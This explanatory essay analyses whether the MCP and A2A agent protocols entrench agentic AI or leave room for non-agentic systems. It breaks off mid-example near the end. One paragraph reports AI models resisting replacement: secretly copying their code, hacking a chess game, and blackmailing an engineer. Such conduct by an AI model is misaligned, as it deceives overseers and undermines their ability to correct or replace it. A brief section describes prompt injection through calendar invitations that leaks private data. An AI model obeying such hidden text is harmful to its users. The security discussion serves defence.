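# Whether the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent lock in AI agents or make them replaceable

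## What are these protocols, and what is in dispute?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A) are open standards for connecting AI systems to other software. A protocol is a set of rules for the messages that two programs exchange, and "open" means that anyone may read the rules and write software that follows them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released MCP in November 2024, and Google released A2A in April 2025. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) calls the two protocols the "de facto interoperability layer for agentic AI", where agentic AI means systems that pursue goals by taking actions. The dispute is whether the protocols' spread could lock software into a form that suits only agentic systems, or could make it easy to replace those systems with a different kind of AI.

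### The integration problem

Suppose M applications each need to use N tools, such as a calendar search or a database query. If developers write a separate connector for every pair, they write M × N connectors. If they all agree on one message format, each application needs only one piece of software to send requests and each tool needs only one to answer them, for a total of M + N. With 10 applications and 200 tools, a shared format reduces the total from 2,000 to 210.

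Latecomers gain the most from a shared protocol. The developers of an eleventh application would have to write one connector instead of 200 custom ones.

These figures slightly overstate how much work the protocol saves, since they hold only if every application needs every tool and every piece is equally hard to write. David Soria Parra, who created MCP with Justin Spahr-Summers at Anthropic, concedes in Stack Overflow's *No need for Ctrl+C when you have MCP* (2026) that MCP can be difficult to implement. He attributes this mostly to OAuth, the standard that lets a user grant one program access to an account held with another. The protocol also saves no work when only one application uses it, since connecting that application to 200 tools takes 201 pieces with the protocol and 200 without it.

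Soria Parra traces MCP to his annoyance at copying code and documents into a chat application and copying the answers out again. Anthropic had asked him to get its engineers and researchers to use AI more. His first idea was a small program, "Claude Connect", that would sit beside Anthropic's desktop application. While talking with Spahr-Summers, he came to see that the problem involved connecting many applications to many sources, which called for a protocol. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* made the same case to the public, arguing that every new data source had needed its own custom implementation and that one standard would replace the separate connectors.

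The Model Context Protocol specification credits "some inspiration" to the Language Server Protocol (LSP), which Microsoft developed to solve a similar problem in code editors. An editor that supports a programming language can complete a half-typed word or jump to a function's definition. Developers used to build that support separately for each editor, often in the language the editor was written in, so supporting C++ meant writing the code in Java for Eclipse and again in TypeScript for Visual Studio Code. Under LSP, they put it in a separate program, a language server, which many editors can call. When Visual Studio Code (2016) announced the protocol, Red Hat was already working on a Java server for any editor that used it.

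When an editor using LSP wants a definition, it sends a file address and cursor position, and receives another address and position in return. Microsoft's *Language Server Protocol* attributes part of the protocol's success to this choice, because cursor positions are far easier to standardise than the internal structures of different programming languages. The server can therefore find the answer by any method. But the messages make sense only to a client that has open files and a cursor, so an editor can be replaced by any other editor but not by a different kind of program.

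### What each protocol connects

MCP connects an AI application to tools and data. In the specification's terms, the application is the host, and it contains a client that connects to a server, the program that offers the tools or data. When someone asks a chat program about tomorrow's appointments, the host passes the question to its large language model (an AI system trained on text). The model generates a request for a calendar lookup, and the client sends it to the calendar's server. The result goes back to the model, which writes the reply.

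A2A connects one AI agent to another. *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager who wants to hire a software engineer. The manager's agent contacts specialised agents to find candidates and later arranges interviews, and another agent helps with background checks. Each agent has an Agent Card, a document listing what it can do, which other agents use to decide whether to give it work. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) describes a common arrangement that uses both standards, in which one agent assigns work to others through A2A and calls tools through MCP.

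### Agents, and the case for something else

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools to take actions it chooses. Asked to arrange a trip to Lisbon, an agent might search for flights, compare hotels, pay for both and write to a colleague there. A non-agentic system answers questions or makes predictions, but its developers have not trained it to bring about outcomes. Given a flight number and a date, it might estimate a 20 per cent chance of delay, and the traveller decides what to do. A chatbot that looks up one database entry at its user's request falls in between, because it uses a tool but hardly pursues a goal.

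Some researchers would like the most capable AI systems to be non-agentic. In *Introducing LawZero*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio announced a non-profit research organisation for this purpose. He cited an experiment in which an AI model, on learning that a new version would replace it, secretly copied its code into the system where the new version was to run. In another, a model facing defeat at chess hacked the computer to win. Anthropic reported in its documentation for Claude 4 that the model could choose to blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement. Bengio reads these results as signs of an implicit drive for self-preservation. That interpretation rests on a handful of cases, but his worry does not depend on it, because a system that deceives people to reach its goals is dangerous whatever the cause.

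Bengio's alternative is Scientist AI, a system trained to explain and predict, which would return the probability that a statement is true given other statements. One proposed use is as a guardrail on somebody else's agent. The system would estimate whether a proposed action is likely to cause harm, and ordinary software would block the action if the risk were too high. Bengio also hopes to build safe agents on the same foundation one day.

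When Bengio announced Scientist AI, it was a research plan, while companies were already selling agents and, he complains, competing in ways that reward haste. The worry that Scientist AI could arrive late is an inference from those two facts, and stating it properly requires four terms from economics.

- A complement is a product whose value depends on another, as a printer cartridge is worth nothing without the printer. MCP servers are complements of the AI systems that call them.
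- A network effect is the gain in a technology's value to each user as more people adopt it. The first person with a telephone had nobody to ring. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, find the same effect in AI agent protocols, and the arithmetic of the lone adopter above shows where it comes from.
- A switching cost is what a user must pay, redo or relearn in order to change technology. Someone who gives up an old email address has to tell the bank, the school and every shop that holds it.
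- Lock-in is a state in which users keep a technology they would not choose afresh, because changing costs too much. Plenty of people still have the email address they picked at nineteen.

If firms spend the years before Scientist AI is ready building tools, training staff and designing procedures around agents, they could keep using agents even if Scientist AI, which is non-agentic, is safer, because switching would mean redoing all that work. This concern doesn't apply if the same tools and procedures would work just as well with Scientist AI.

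### Entrenchment, replaceability or neither

Few authors have argued the question in this form, so readers have to piece together the positions from what the protocols' makers say about agents and vendors. Applying those statements to non-agentic systems is an inference.

On the entrenchment view, the standards are filling the software world with interfaces made for agents. The first design principle that Surapaneni and colleagues list for A2A is to "embrace agentic capabilities", which they explain as letting agents work together "without limiting an agent to a 'tool'". A year later, Google's *How A2A is building a world of collaborative agents* explained why ordinary application programming interfaces (APIs), the fixed sets of requests that programs answer, were unsuitable: "APIs are rigid and deterministic; agents are fluid and autonomous." MCP's makers use broader language, but they also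 had agents in mind from the start. Anthropic quoted the chief technology officer of Block, an early adopter, as wanting to use the protocol "to build agentic systems". Soria Parra told Stack Overflow that he and his colleagues could leave tool definitions fairly loose because a "somewhat intelligent model on the other side" would work out when and how to call them.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Launch posts are advertisements that show what the sponsors hoped to sell, which may be more than the protocols' messages require. Soria Parra's remark is about intelligence, not the pursuit of goals. A non-agentic system intelligent enough to estimate the probability of a scientific hypothesis could presumably read the description of a calendar tool.

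The case for replaceability starts with the interface. An MCP server receives a request in the correct format and returns a result. The exchange need not depend on whether an agent, a plain script or a person made the request, so an agent can be replaced without changing the server. The Model Context Protocol specification lists chat interfaces and "custom AI workflows" among the protocol's uses, and neither has to be an agent. Even for A2A, Surapaneni and colleagues look forward to collaboration among agents "regardless of their underlying technologies". A common standard also reduces integration work, because the developers of a non-agentic system could reach all 200 tools by writing one client instead of 200 custom connectors. Without that standard, the first agents would keep their lead for much longer.

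But a system can comply with a standard and still have little use for the tools it can call. If most of the 200 tools send payments, delete files or book flights, a system that only estimates probabilities gains little from access to them unless other software decides when to act on its estimates.

The protocols may also matter little either way. Companies want agents because they hope to save labour, and they would presumably have built them on older interfaces if neither standard had existed. Programmers can also write adapters that translate one message format into another, which limits both the harm a badly designed standard can do and the good a well-designed one can. Soria Parra comes close to part of this view. He hopes that MCP will become the industry's standard, but he would accept another and fears having none. If he is right, it matters a good deal that some standard exists, but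 much less which one. His view doesn't settle whether a successor would be designed for agents to the same degree, though that seems likely if the same companies wrote it for the same customers.

### A format, a vendor or a kind of system

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "lock-in", because a standard can lock in three different things.

The wire format is the exact form of the messages. The internet's history offers a possible case of lock-in at this level. In the 1980s the main competitor to TCP/IP, the pair of protocols that carries internet traffic, was a model called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), which the European Community, IBM and the standards bodies themselves backed. But TCP/IP already had users, and as Bucknall and colleagues recount, by the early 1990s many of the committees working on OSI were coordinating by email over TCP/IP. It is doubtful that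 this was lock-in in the strict sense, since OSI's specifications were so complex that working implementations were hard to build, and users might well have chosen TCP/IP afresh. The case does show that official support can do little against a standard people already use. If MCP's format settles in the same way, non-agentic systems will have to use it, which is no great hardship if the format suits them.

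The sponsors of both protocols make their clearest promises about switching vendors, the companies that supply AI systems. An early version of MCP's documentation, quoted in BMann Consulting's *Model Context Protocol*, offered "the flexibility to switch between LLM [large language model] providers and vendors". When the Linux Foundation (2025), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, took over A2A from Google, it said the protocol would help in "mitigating vendor lock-in" by letting organisations combine agents from many sources. If both promises came true in full, a firm could replace one company's agent with another's in an afternoon, but it would still be using an agent.

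The worry about Scientist AI concerns agents as a kind of system, so freedom to change vendors is poor evidence about it. Petrol stations, for example, do not tie drivers to one carmaker, because any maker's petrol car can use the same pumps. But the pumps are useless to electric cars, and each new station makes petrol cars a little more attractive. Conversely, a company whose customers could not leave might replace its agent with a non-agentic system overnight, provided the new system did the work they paid for.

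The Model Context Protocol home page instead compares MCP to a USB-C port, which connects almost any device with a matching plug. Whether MCP and A2A are more like the port or the petrol pump depends on what a system must be able to send and receive to use them, and on whether the tools it can then reach are useful to a system that only answers questions.

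## What does MCP require of a system that uses it?

MCP requires a system to send correctly formed messages and parse the replies. It doesn't require a language model or a goal, and a short script can follow every rule for calling a tool. But tool developers write descriptions, error messages and instructions for a language model to read and work out what to do next. A script can't do this, so a programmer has to work out its steps beforehand.

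The current specification uses its release date, 2026-07-28, as its version number. Like many internet standards, it uses capitalised words to show how binding each rule is. MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that developers may set aside for good reason, and MAY marks an option. Much of the advice to makers of AI applications is marked SHOULD.

### Finding out what a server offers

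A host can run several clients at once, and Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes every request they send as self-contained. The requests follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a general convention for asking another program to run a named procedure. The Language Server Protocol, which is unrelated to AI, uses the same convention.

A client that has no information about a server can begin with a `server/discover` request. Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) requires every server to be able to answer with the protocol versions it supports and the features it offers. A client already set up to use a particular tool can call it without sending this request first. If the client uses a protocol version the server doesn't support, the server returns an error listing the versions it does. A developer writing a script for one familiar server would probably skip discovery.

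The server's answer can also include an `instructions` field, which holds "natural-language guidance for LLMs". A client can ignore this field and still comply with MCP, losing only the guidance.

Next, the client can request the list of tools with `tools/list`. For a calendar, the reply might contain a tool named `find_events`, a description such as "Find the events on a given date", and an input schema. The schema is a machine-readable description of the arguments the tool accepts, which here would be one piece of text called `date`. A program without AI can use the schema to check a request before sending it, or to draw a web form with a date field.

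A tool's description is harder for a program to use because it is ordinary prose. But Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) defines it as a "human-readable description of functionality", and a programmer can read it once and write the call by hand. The specification also recommends that servers list their tools in the same order every time, partly so that companies that run language models can reuse earlier work when a prompt begins the same way. This creates no extra work for other clients.

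A server may show different tools to different users, depending on the credentials that come with the request. Someone who has permission only to read a calendar might never see the tool that deletes appointments.

### A tool call, field by field

To look up the events on 8 October, the client sends this message:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "find_events",
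    "arguments": { "date": "2026-10-08" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

- `jsonrpc` gives the version of the message convention.
- `id` is a label that the client chooses and the server copies into its reply, so that the client can match the two.
- `method` names the operation, which here is to run a tool.
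- `params` holds the details. Inside it, `name` identifies the tool and `arguments` supplies the values that the tool's schema calls for.
- `_meta` holds information about the request itself: the protocol version, and any optional features that the client supports. The empty braces mean that it supports none.

None of these fields describes a model or a goal, so a script could fill in the current date and send the message every morning at seven.

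According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), a server must reject any request that omits the protocol version or the client's capabilities. A server would therefore have to reject the shortened example in the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, because its `_meta` contains only the client's name and version. The name and version are recommended but optional, servers can't verify them, and the specification advises developers not to change a server's behavior based on them. The specification has no field for whether the client is an agent, a script or a person, so a developer who wanted to serve only agents would have no standard field to check.

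When the message travels over the web, the client repeats the method and the tool's name in the HTTP headers, which come before the body of the request. A company's network gateway can use those headers to block calls to a tool named `delete_event`, whatever kind of system sent them. The script's author may also have to obtain credentials for the calendar through OAuth, just as an agent's developers would.

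If all goes well, the server replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{ "type": "text", "text": "09:30 Dentist" }],
    "structuredContent": {
      "events": [{ "start": "09:30", "title": "Dentist" }]
    },
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The `resultType` shows that the call has finished. The `content` field holds text for a reader, while `structuredContent` holds the same facts in a form a program can parse. If the server has published an output schema, `structuredContent` must match it, so a script can find the start time without interpreting a sentence.

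But output schemas are optional, and a server may return only prose. A script that extracts a time from prose can break when the server's developer rewords the reply. A system with a language model has an advantage over a script here, whether or not it is an agent.

Errors follow the same pattern. If the client requests a tool that doesn't exist, it gets a numerical error code, which any program can handle. If it requests a flight on a date that has passed, the result sets `isError` to true and includes a sentence explaining the mistake. The specification recommends passing that sentence to the language model so that it can correct the date and try again, but a script can't do much with it except display it to a person.

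In the specification's diagram of the exchange, a language model selects the tool and later processes the result. But the model communicates only with the client, inside the host, and MCP's message rules cover only what passes between client and server, so the host's developer can replace the model with something else. An official extension called MCP Apps already does this in a small way by letting a server supply an interactive page for the host to display. The user can choose an action by clicking on the page, without a model having to choose it. According to the Model Context Protocol release-candidate post, that action goes through the same consent checks as a direct tool call.

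### Who is supposed to be in control

A server can offer three things: tools, resources (such as files and database records), and prompts (ready-made templates for instructing a model). The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification calls prompts "user-controlled" because a person picks them, for instance from a menu. It calls resources "application-controlled" because the host's code fetches them and decides what to attach.

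The MCP specification calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the language model can find and call them on its own initiative. The designers had agents in mind, but the specification doesn't require that an agent use the tools. Its next paragraph lets developers offer tools through any interface and states that the protocol "does not mandate any specific user interaction model".

MCP also recommends human oversight without requiring it. There SHOULD always be a person who can refuse a tool call, and applications SHOULD show which tools the model can reach and ask for confirmation. An agent that deletes files overnight with nobody watching may be ignoring good advice, but it complies with the protocol, as a plain script can.

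Resources suit a non-agentic system particularly well. Suppose a lawyer wants to know how likely a contract is to contain a penalty for late delivery. The host fetches the contract as a resource and attaches it to the question, and the system returns a probability without choosing or calling anything. But servers don't have to offer resources. If a server makes its contracts available only through a search tool, someone or something has to decide what to search for.

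### How far a client can trust a tool's labels

Anyone who wants an AI system to read but not act needs to know which tools change things. MCP has labels for this purpose, called annotations. A March post by Model Context Protocol (2026) lists the four that describe behaviour and the value a client should assume for each one when it is missing.

| Annotation | What it indicates | Assumed if missing |
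|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, as opposed to only adding | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties, such as websites | True |

By default, MCP treats an unlabelled tool as one that may destroy data and interact with outside parties, even if it only reports the time.

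A server's developer writes these labels, and nothing in the protocol checks them. A tool labelled read-only can delete a user's files. The specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. During the original review, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag that it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, thought that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of the official documentation for one of MCP's programming libraries, is stricter. It warns clients never to base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

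So a bank that runs its own servers could use the annotations to give a non-agentic system only read-only tools. The same filter would give no protection against a server downloaded from a stranger. It would also exclude many harmless tools, since many servers ship without annotations and the defaults treat every unannotated tool as dangerous. When the post appeared, no MCP client let users filter tools by annotation. The closest widely used feature was a read-only mode on GitHub's server, which about 17 per cent of the server's users had switched on.

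Restricted credentials are a better safeguard than labels. If the system's account has no permission to delete anything, a deletion will fail regardless of the label. To prevent data theft, the maintainers likewise recommend network controls or a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running programs) instead of labels.

Even an accurate read-only label doesn't make a tool harmless. The post cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", in which an AI system can see private data, read text from untrusted sources and send messages out. An attacker who hides instructions in a calendar invitation may then get the system to send the private data elsewhere. Removing every tool that sends email isn't enough, because a tool that only fetches web pages can leak data by including it in the web address it requests. The risk comes from the combination of tools, so a label on a single tool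 can't describe it.

### Questions in the middle of a call

When a server needs more information to finish a call, it returns a result whose type is `input_required`, along with its questions. The client collects the answers and sends the original call again with the answers attached, under a new `id`. If the server supplied a text value called `requestState`, the client sends that back too, so the server doesn't have to keep a record of the first attempt.

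In the release announcement, Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, welcomed the mechanism because it lets a tool check with the user before it acts. His examples were the cost of a new project and a query that would delete data.

A client has to declare in advance that it can handle such questions. The calendar request above declared no optional capabilities, so a server that couldn't proceed without an answer would have to refuse it and return an error listing the missing capabilities. A script therefore can't use any tool that requires confirmation unless its author adds a way to ask somebody. An agent whose developers left out that feature would get the same refusal. The mechanism favours systems with a person available to answer, and a system that answers a user's questions is at least as likely to have one as an agent working alone.

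### What the 2026 revision changed

Until July 2026, a client had to send an `initialize` message, wait for the reply and confirm that it was ready before it could call a tool. The server could also issue a session ID, which the client had to attach to every later request. The 2026 revision removed both this handshake and the sessions.

In their proposal *Make MCP Stateless*, Hefner and Roth (2025) argue against the handshake on engineering grounds. A busy service runs many copies of its server and spreads requests among them. If one copy holds a client's session, the other copies can't handle that client's requests, and the session is lost if that copy crashes. The argument applies to any client, agentic or not. Script authors gain slightly more than most from removing the handshake, because the client now sends one message instead of three.

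The case against sessions was that applications did not agree on what a session was. Alexander (2026), in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, found that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one session open from launch until they closed. If a shopping server tied a basket to the session, it would lose the basket between tool calls in ChatGPT and share it among all the user's conversations in one of those desktop applications. The Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, describes a related risk that instructions from one conversation can influence another through the same server.

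Few developers relied on sessions anyway. In an automated survey that Alexander cites, 90 per cent of a random sample of 1,000 open-source MCP servers did not use the session ID in their own code, and only 2.5 per cent stored application data under it. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because a language model classified the servers and the sample left out private ones, but the gap is very wide.

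The revision also deprecated Sampling, so it still works but new software should avoid it. Sampling lets a server request output from the client's language model, such as a summary of a long report the server has found. It is the MCP feature that most clearly assumes the client has a language model, although clients were never required to support it.

Van Gent (2026) gives practical reasons for the deprecation in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*. Few clients had adopted Sampling since its release in November 2024, because a proper implementation needed human approval, a way of choosing models and protection against malicious servers. Van Gent recommends that servers call a model provider directly instead. The Italian company noze points out in *MCP 2026-07-28* that the server's developer then needs an account with a provider and has to pay for the model's output.

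This change has mixed consequences for replaceability. A client without a language model will miss out on less, because new servers shouldn't expect it to provide one. But a server that needs a model will now use its own, which the user may not be able to choose. Someone who replaces a host's agent with a non-agentic system could still be calling an agent behind a tool without knowing it. Under Sampling, the server would at least have had to use the model the user had chosen.

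Support for long-running jobs also moved out of the core protocol, into the Tasks extension. It covers tool calls that take too long for the client to wait, such as rendering a film. The server returns an identifier instead of a result, and the client checks back periodically with `tasks/get` until the job is done. (A2A uses "task" differently, for a unit of work that one agent hands to another.) The maintainers had included Tasks in the previous version as an experiment, and after seeing it used in production they decided that it needed a redesign and belonged in an extension. Swami Sivasubramanian of Amazon Web Services, which contributed Tasks, praised it for supporting "reliable, long-running agents". A script can also use it to check on a job every five minutes, and a client that doesn't need long jobs can leave the extension out.

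In *MCP Is Deprecating Sampling, Roots, and Logging* (2026), the developer Algis Dumbris described the proposals for these removals as reducing MCP to a "lean stateless tool-calling layer". Most of the removals do make MCP easier for simple clients to use. The method that replaced sessions is the most likely exception.

### State that the caller has to carry

Without sessions, a shopping server needs another way to link requests to the same basket. The specification's solution is an explicit handle, an identifier that the client receives from one call and includes in later ones. For example, the client calls `create_basket`, gets back a `basket_id` such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, and sends it with every call to `add_item` and again when it pays.

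Both the specification and Alexander's proposal describe this work as the model's job. In the specification's words, "the model is responsible for carrying `basket_id` forward". In Alexander's main example, an agent called the orchestrator directs several subagents that research products in parallel. The subagents need to share one basket, but each needs its own web browser. A session would have forced them to share both or neither. With handles, the orchestrator gives every subagent the same `basket_id` and lets each create its own `browser_id`.

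He also argues that handles reduce traffic. When a server's list of tools could vary by session, every subagent had to fetch the list from every server, so 20 subagents using 10 servers made 200 requests. Now the orchestrator can fetch each list once and share it with the subagents, which takes 10 requests.

These changes could be read as evidence that MCP now requires a planner. The server used to keep track of the basket. Now the caller has to work out that it needs one, create it, store the identifier and start again if the basket expires. The order of the steps is also now conveyed through text. Under the old rules, a database server could hide its `query` tool until the client had called `connect_database`. Under the new ones, both tools are visible from the start, and a client that tries `query` too early gets an error message telling it to connect first. Alexander acknowledges that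 nothing in the protocol marks a `basket_id` as a handle. The caller has to infer from names and descriptions that the output of one tool belongs in the input of another, and he leaves a formal way of declaring the link to a later proposal.

But the caller has to keep track of the identifier, and ordinary programs do this more reliably than language models. Alexander considers the objection that a model might garble an identifier or lose it when the host shortens a long conversation. He replies that current models already handle file paths and web addresses reliably, though he cites no test. A script avoids the problem because it stores the identifier in a variable and copies it exactly. Ordinary web services have worked this way for decades, according to the release-candidate post, and their callers were mostly plain programs.

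Using handles does require working out the sequence of calls. A programmer can do this once, in advance, for a known job on a known server. If the server is unfamiliar, the system has to read the tool descriptions at run time and recognize that `create_basket` comes before `add_item`. This requires understanding language, but a non-agentic model could do it by answering one question at a time, while ordinary code stores the identifiers and decides whether to make each call.

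The revision can't have added much to this burden, because only 2.5 per cent of the surveyed servers kept application data in sessions, and only their callers have new bookkeeping to do. Alexander lists well-known services that already used explicit identifiers, including GitHub, where a client creates a pull request (a proposed code change), receives its number and uses that number to update or merge it.

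Handles even make it easier to replace an agent partway through a job. A `basket_id` works from another conversation or program if the account has permission to use it, whereas a session's basket could only be referred to from within that session. For example, an agent could fill the basket with office chairs, a non-agentic system could estimate the chance that the order breaks the company's spending rules, and a ten-line script could then pay for the chairs or empty the basket. The Agentic AI Foundation adds that handles let auditors see state that was previously hidden in the connection.

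## What does A2A require of a system that uses it?

Under A2A, a system that takes work from others must publish an Agent Card, accept messages in a standard format, and reply with either an answer or a record of work in progress. It doesn't need a language model or a goal, though most of A2A's vocabulary describes handing a whole job to an agent. Whoever hands over the job can't see what kind of system is doing it.

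Version 1.0 came out in March 2026, and Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) describes it as the first stable version. The Agentic AI Foundation, which is taking over the protocol according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), lists four things that A2A standardises:

- An Agent Card describes a system and how to reach it.
- A message carries a request, a question or a reply.
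- A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a current state.
- An artifact is something the task has produced, such as a document.

As in MCP, the client makes requests and the server answers them. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines a client as "an application or agent", so an ordinary program qualifies. It defines a server as "an agent or agentic system", but the rules that follow cover the server's card and messages and include no test of whether the server is an agent.

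### The Agent Card

Every card must include the system's name, a description, a version number, at least one web address, the optional features the system supports, and the types of data it accepts and returns. The card must also list the system's skills, each with a name, a description and tags. The provider can add sample requests to each skill.

The sample card in the specification describes a route planner. One of its skills finds the best driving route in current traffic, and the sample requests include one in plain English and one in JSON, the structured format used in the MCP examples above. Satellite navigation devices were finding such routes long before anyone built agents from language models.

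Unlike an MCP tool, an A2A skill has no input schema and names only broad data types such as plain text or JSON. A script's author therefore has to learn from the provider's documentation which fields to send. A client with a language model can write its request in English, though the server may not understand it.

A client can look for an Agent Card at a standard address on the provider's website, search a registry, or use an address that a programmer has given it. The last is the easiest for a script. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery* noted in 2025 that the protocol had no standard interface for searching registries. Kin Lane, who added a section for Agent Cards to an existing API catalogue, concluded that most published cards are not actually A2A (*Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, 2026). The Agentic AI Foundation lists a new standard address for the card and new names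 for the protocol's methods, so a client written for an early version may need updating.

A2A lets a provider sign its card but doesn't require it. The provider computes a signature from the card's contents with a private key, and a client uses the matching public key to check that nobody has altered the card since. The specification recommends that clients verify a signature before they trust a card. A valid signature shows who published the card but not whether its description is true, so a company could sign a card that falsely describes an agent as a calculator.

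### One job from start to finish

Suppose a company's travel assistant wants a travel agency's system to book a flight to Lisbon for an employee called Ana. The assistant sends a message containing the text "Book Ana a flight to Lisbon on 12 November". A message can also contain a file, a link or structured data. The agency's system creates a task, which might go through these states:

| State | What happens to the booking |
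|---|---|
| Submitted | The agency's system acknowledges the request and gives the task an identifier. |
| Working | It searches for flights. |
| Input required | It asks which city Ana is leaving from. The client answers "Madrid" and includes the task's identifier. |
| Working | It finds a seat for €140. |
| Authorisation required | It asks for approval to spend the money. |
| Working | It receives the approval and buys the ticket. |
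| Completed | It returns the ticket as an artifact. |

The task could also end in three other ways. The agency's system could reject it, perhaps because the agency doesn't sell flights to Lisbon. The task could fail because the airline's website is down. Or the client could ask to cancel it, although the specification doesn't guarantee that cancelling will work, and the system may already have bought the ticket.

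Once a task has ended, it accepts no more messages. If Ana wants a different seat, the client has to start a new task, which can refer to the old one.

If the travel assistant is doing a task for another system, it can mark its own task as needing authorisation and so pass the request back along the chain until it reaches a person. The specification recommends sending credentials straight to the system that needs them, over a separate secure channel, so the systems in between don't receive them. But the server's developer decides when to request approval. The specification mentions human approval before a destructive action only as an example, so a system that spent the €140 without requesting approval would still comply with A2A.

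By default, the client's request stays open until the task ends or needs something from the client. For longer jobs, the client can ask for an immediate reply and then check back every few minutes. If the server supports it, the client can instead get a notification at its own web address, or keep a connection open and stream updates. A stream can deliver a long report one section at a time, with a marker on the last section. A client that loses its connection may miss some status messages, so the specification recommends putting results in artifacts, which the client can fetch later.

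A script can handle most of what A2A requires, because the task states are fixed labels and a programmer can write a rule for each. But a question from the other agent, such as "Which city is Ana leaving from?", arrives as ordinary text, and a script can only pass it to a person or abandon the task.

### What the client can't see

A2A treats the server as opaque. The client gets the server's card, the task's state and whatever the server sends back, but not its model, plans, memory or tools. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* explains that this protects private data and intellectual property. For example, a travel agency may not want its customers or competitors to know how it finds cheap seats.

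The system behind a card therefore doesn't have to be an agent. If a card offers to estimate flight delays, a forecasting model could produce the estimates, or a fixed program could look up how often each flight was late last year. Airport staff could even type the answers by hand, since A2A allows for tasks that take a very long time. The client would see the same kinds of messages in each case, all labeled "agent", because A2A puts that label on every message from a server. The provider could replace the staff with the forecasting model, and its clients would not have to change anything.

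The client also can't learn from the protocol whether it has reached an agent. The card has no standard field for the kind of system behind it. A provider could write "non-agentic" in the description, but the client would have to trust the provider. The system that answers might also pass the work to an agent elsewhere without telling the client.

This is a problem for anyone who wants a non-agentic system for safety reasons. A hospital that buys risk estimates from such a system may want to be sure that nothing behind the card is pursuing its own goals. For that, it would need a contract, an audit or some other evidence from outside the protocol. It can also limit any damage by giving the service no credentials for the hospital's systems, though this doesn't restrict what the service does elsewhere.

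### How agent-shaped is the vocabulary?

Surapaneni and colleagues wanted A2A to treat agents as more than tools, and its vocabulary suits a system that takes charge of a piece of work. Servers are "agents" with "skills". When a server rejects a task, the specification explains that "the agent has decided to not perform the task". *Life of a Task*, an early guide to the protocol from the A2A Project, describes agents negotiating over whether to accept a task.

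A2A requires less of a system than its terms suggest. The specification calls a skill "largely a descriptive concept". A fixed program can reject a task, as a web form does when somebody leaves out the date. The specification also refers to negotiating the form of an exchange, but in the basic mechanism the client lists the data types it accepts, and the server should take that list into account. Web browsers and servers have done much the same for decades. Negotiating over whether to accept a task takes more understanding, but a server can skip it.

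A2A also allows a simple question and answer, in which the server replies with a single message and never creates a task. The A2A Project's guide places agents that only work this way at the first of three levels, and suggests that most of them would be thin wrappers around a language model and some simple tools. In the specification's first worked example, the client asks about today's weather and the server returns a task that is already complete, with a one-sentence forecast as its artifact.

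The specification requires every implementation to support fetching, listing and cancelling tasks, so even a service that never creates tasks has to answer those requests, if only with an empty list or an error. This shouldn't be much work, because ready-made libraries can handle it. Microsoft (2026) advertises that its developers can put an existing agent behind A2A with a few lines of code.

The size of the jobs that people hand over does more to favour agents. An MCP host decides which tool to call next, whereas an A2A client can hand over the whole booking and let the server choose the steps. A delay estimator can't replace the travel agency's system, because it can't book anything. To use the estimator, the company would have to split the job up again, with the estimator supplying a probability and other software choosing the flight and paying for it. That could be a lot of work for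 a company that has built its procedures around handing over whole jobs.

### A service that returns only a probability

Here is a card for the delay estimator, with every field that A2A requires:

```json
{
  "name": "Flight Delay Estimator",
  "description": "Estimates the probability that a flight will arrive more than 30 minutes late. Takes no other action.",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
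    "url": "https://delays.example.com/a2a",
    "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0"
  }],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": false },
  "defaultInputModes": ["application/json"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
  "skills": [{
    "id": "delay-probability",
    "name": "Delay probability",
    "description": "Takes a flight number and a date.",
    "tags": ["flights", "forecasting"]
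  }]
}
```

Everything on this card is accurate and unforced, though A2A's name for it, "Agent Card", may be a stretch. The only assurance that the system will take no other action is the provider's promise.

The service could answer with a plain message and use no task states. If it created tasks, most would go straight to "completed". It could use "input required" when the client forgets the date, "rejected" when the flight doesn't exist and "failed" when its source of flight data is down. It would rarely need to ask for authorisation. Creating a task takes slightly more work than sending a message, but it gives the answer an identifier that an auditor could use to look up the estimate for as long as the service keeps the record.

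Deciding where to put the uncertainty is harder. A2A has no standard field for a probability, and the task's state can't express one. "Completed" means the service has finished its work, so a task that returns an estimate of 50 per cent has the same state as one that returns 99 per cent. The provider has three options.

An agent could answer in a sentence, such as "There is a 20 per cent chance of a delay". A person or a language model can read this, but a script may not be able to. An agent that summarises the answer for another agent might also shorten it to "the flight should be on time".

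Structured data is more precise:

```json
{
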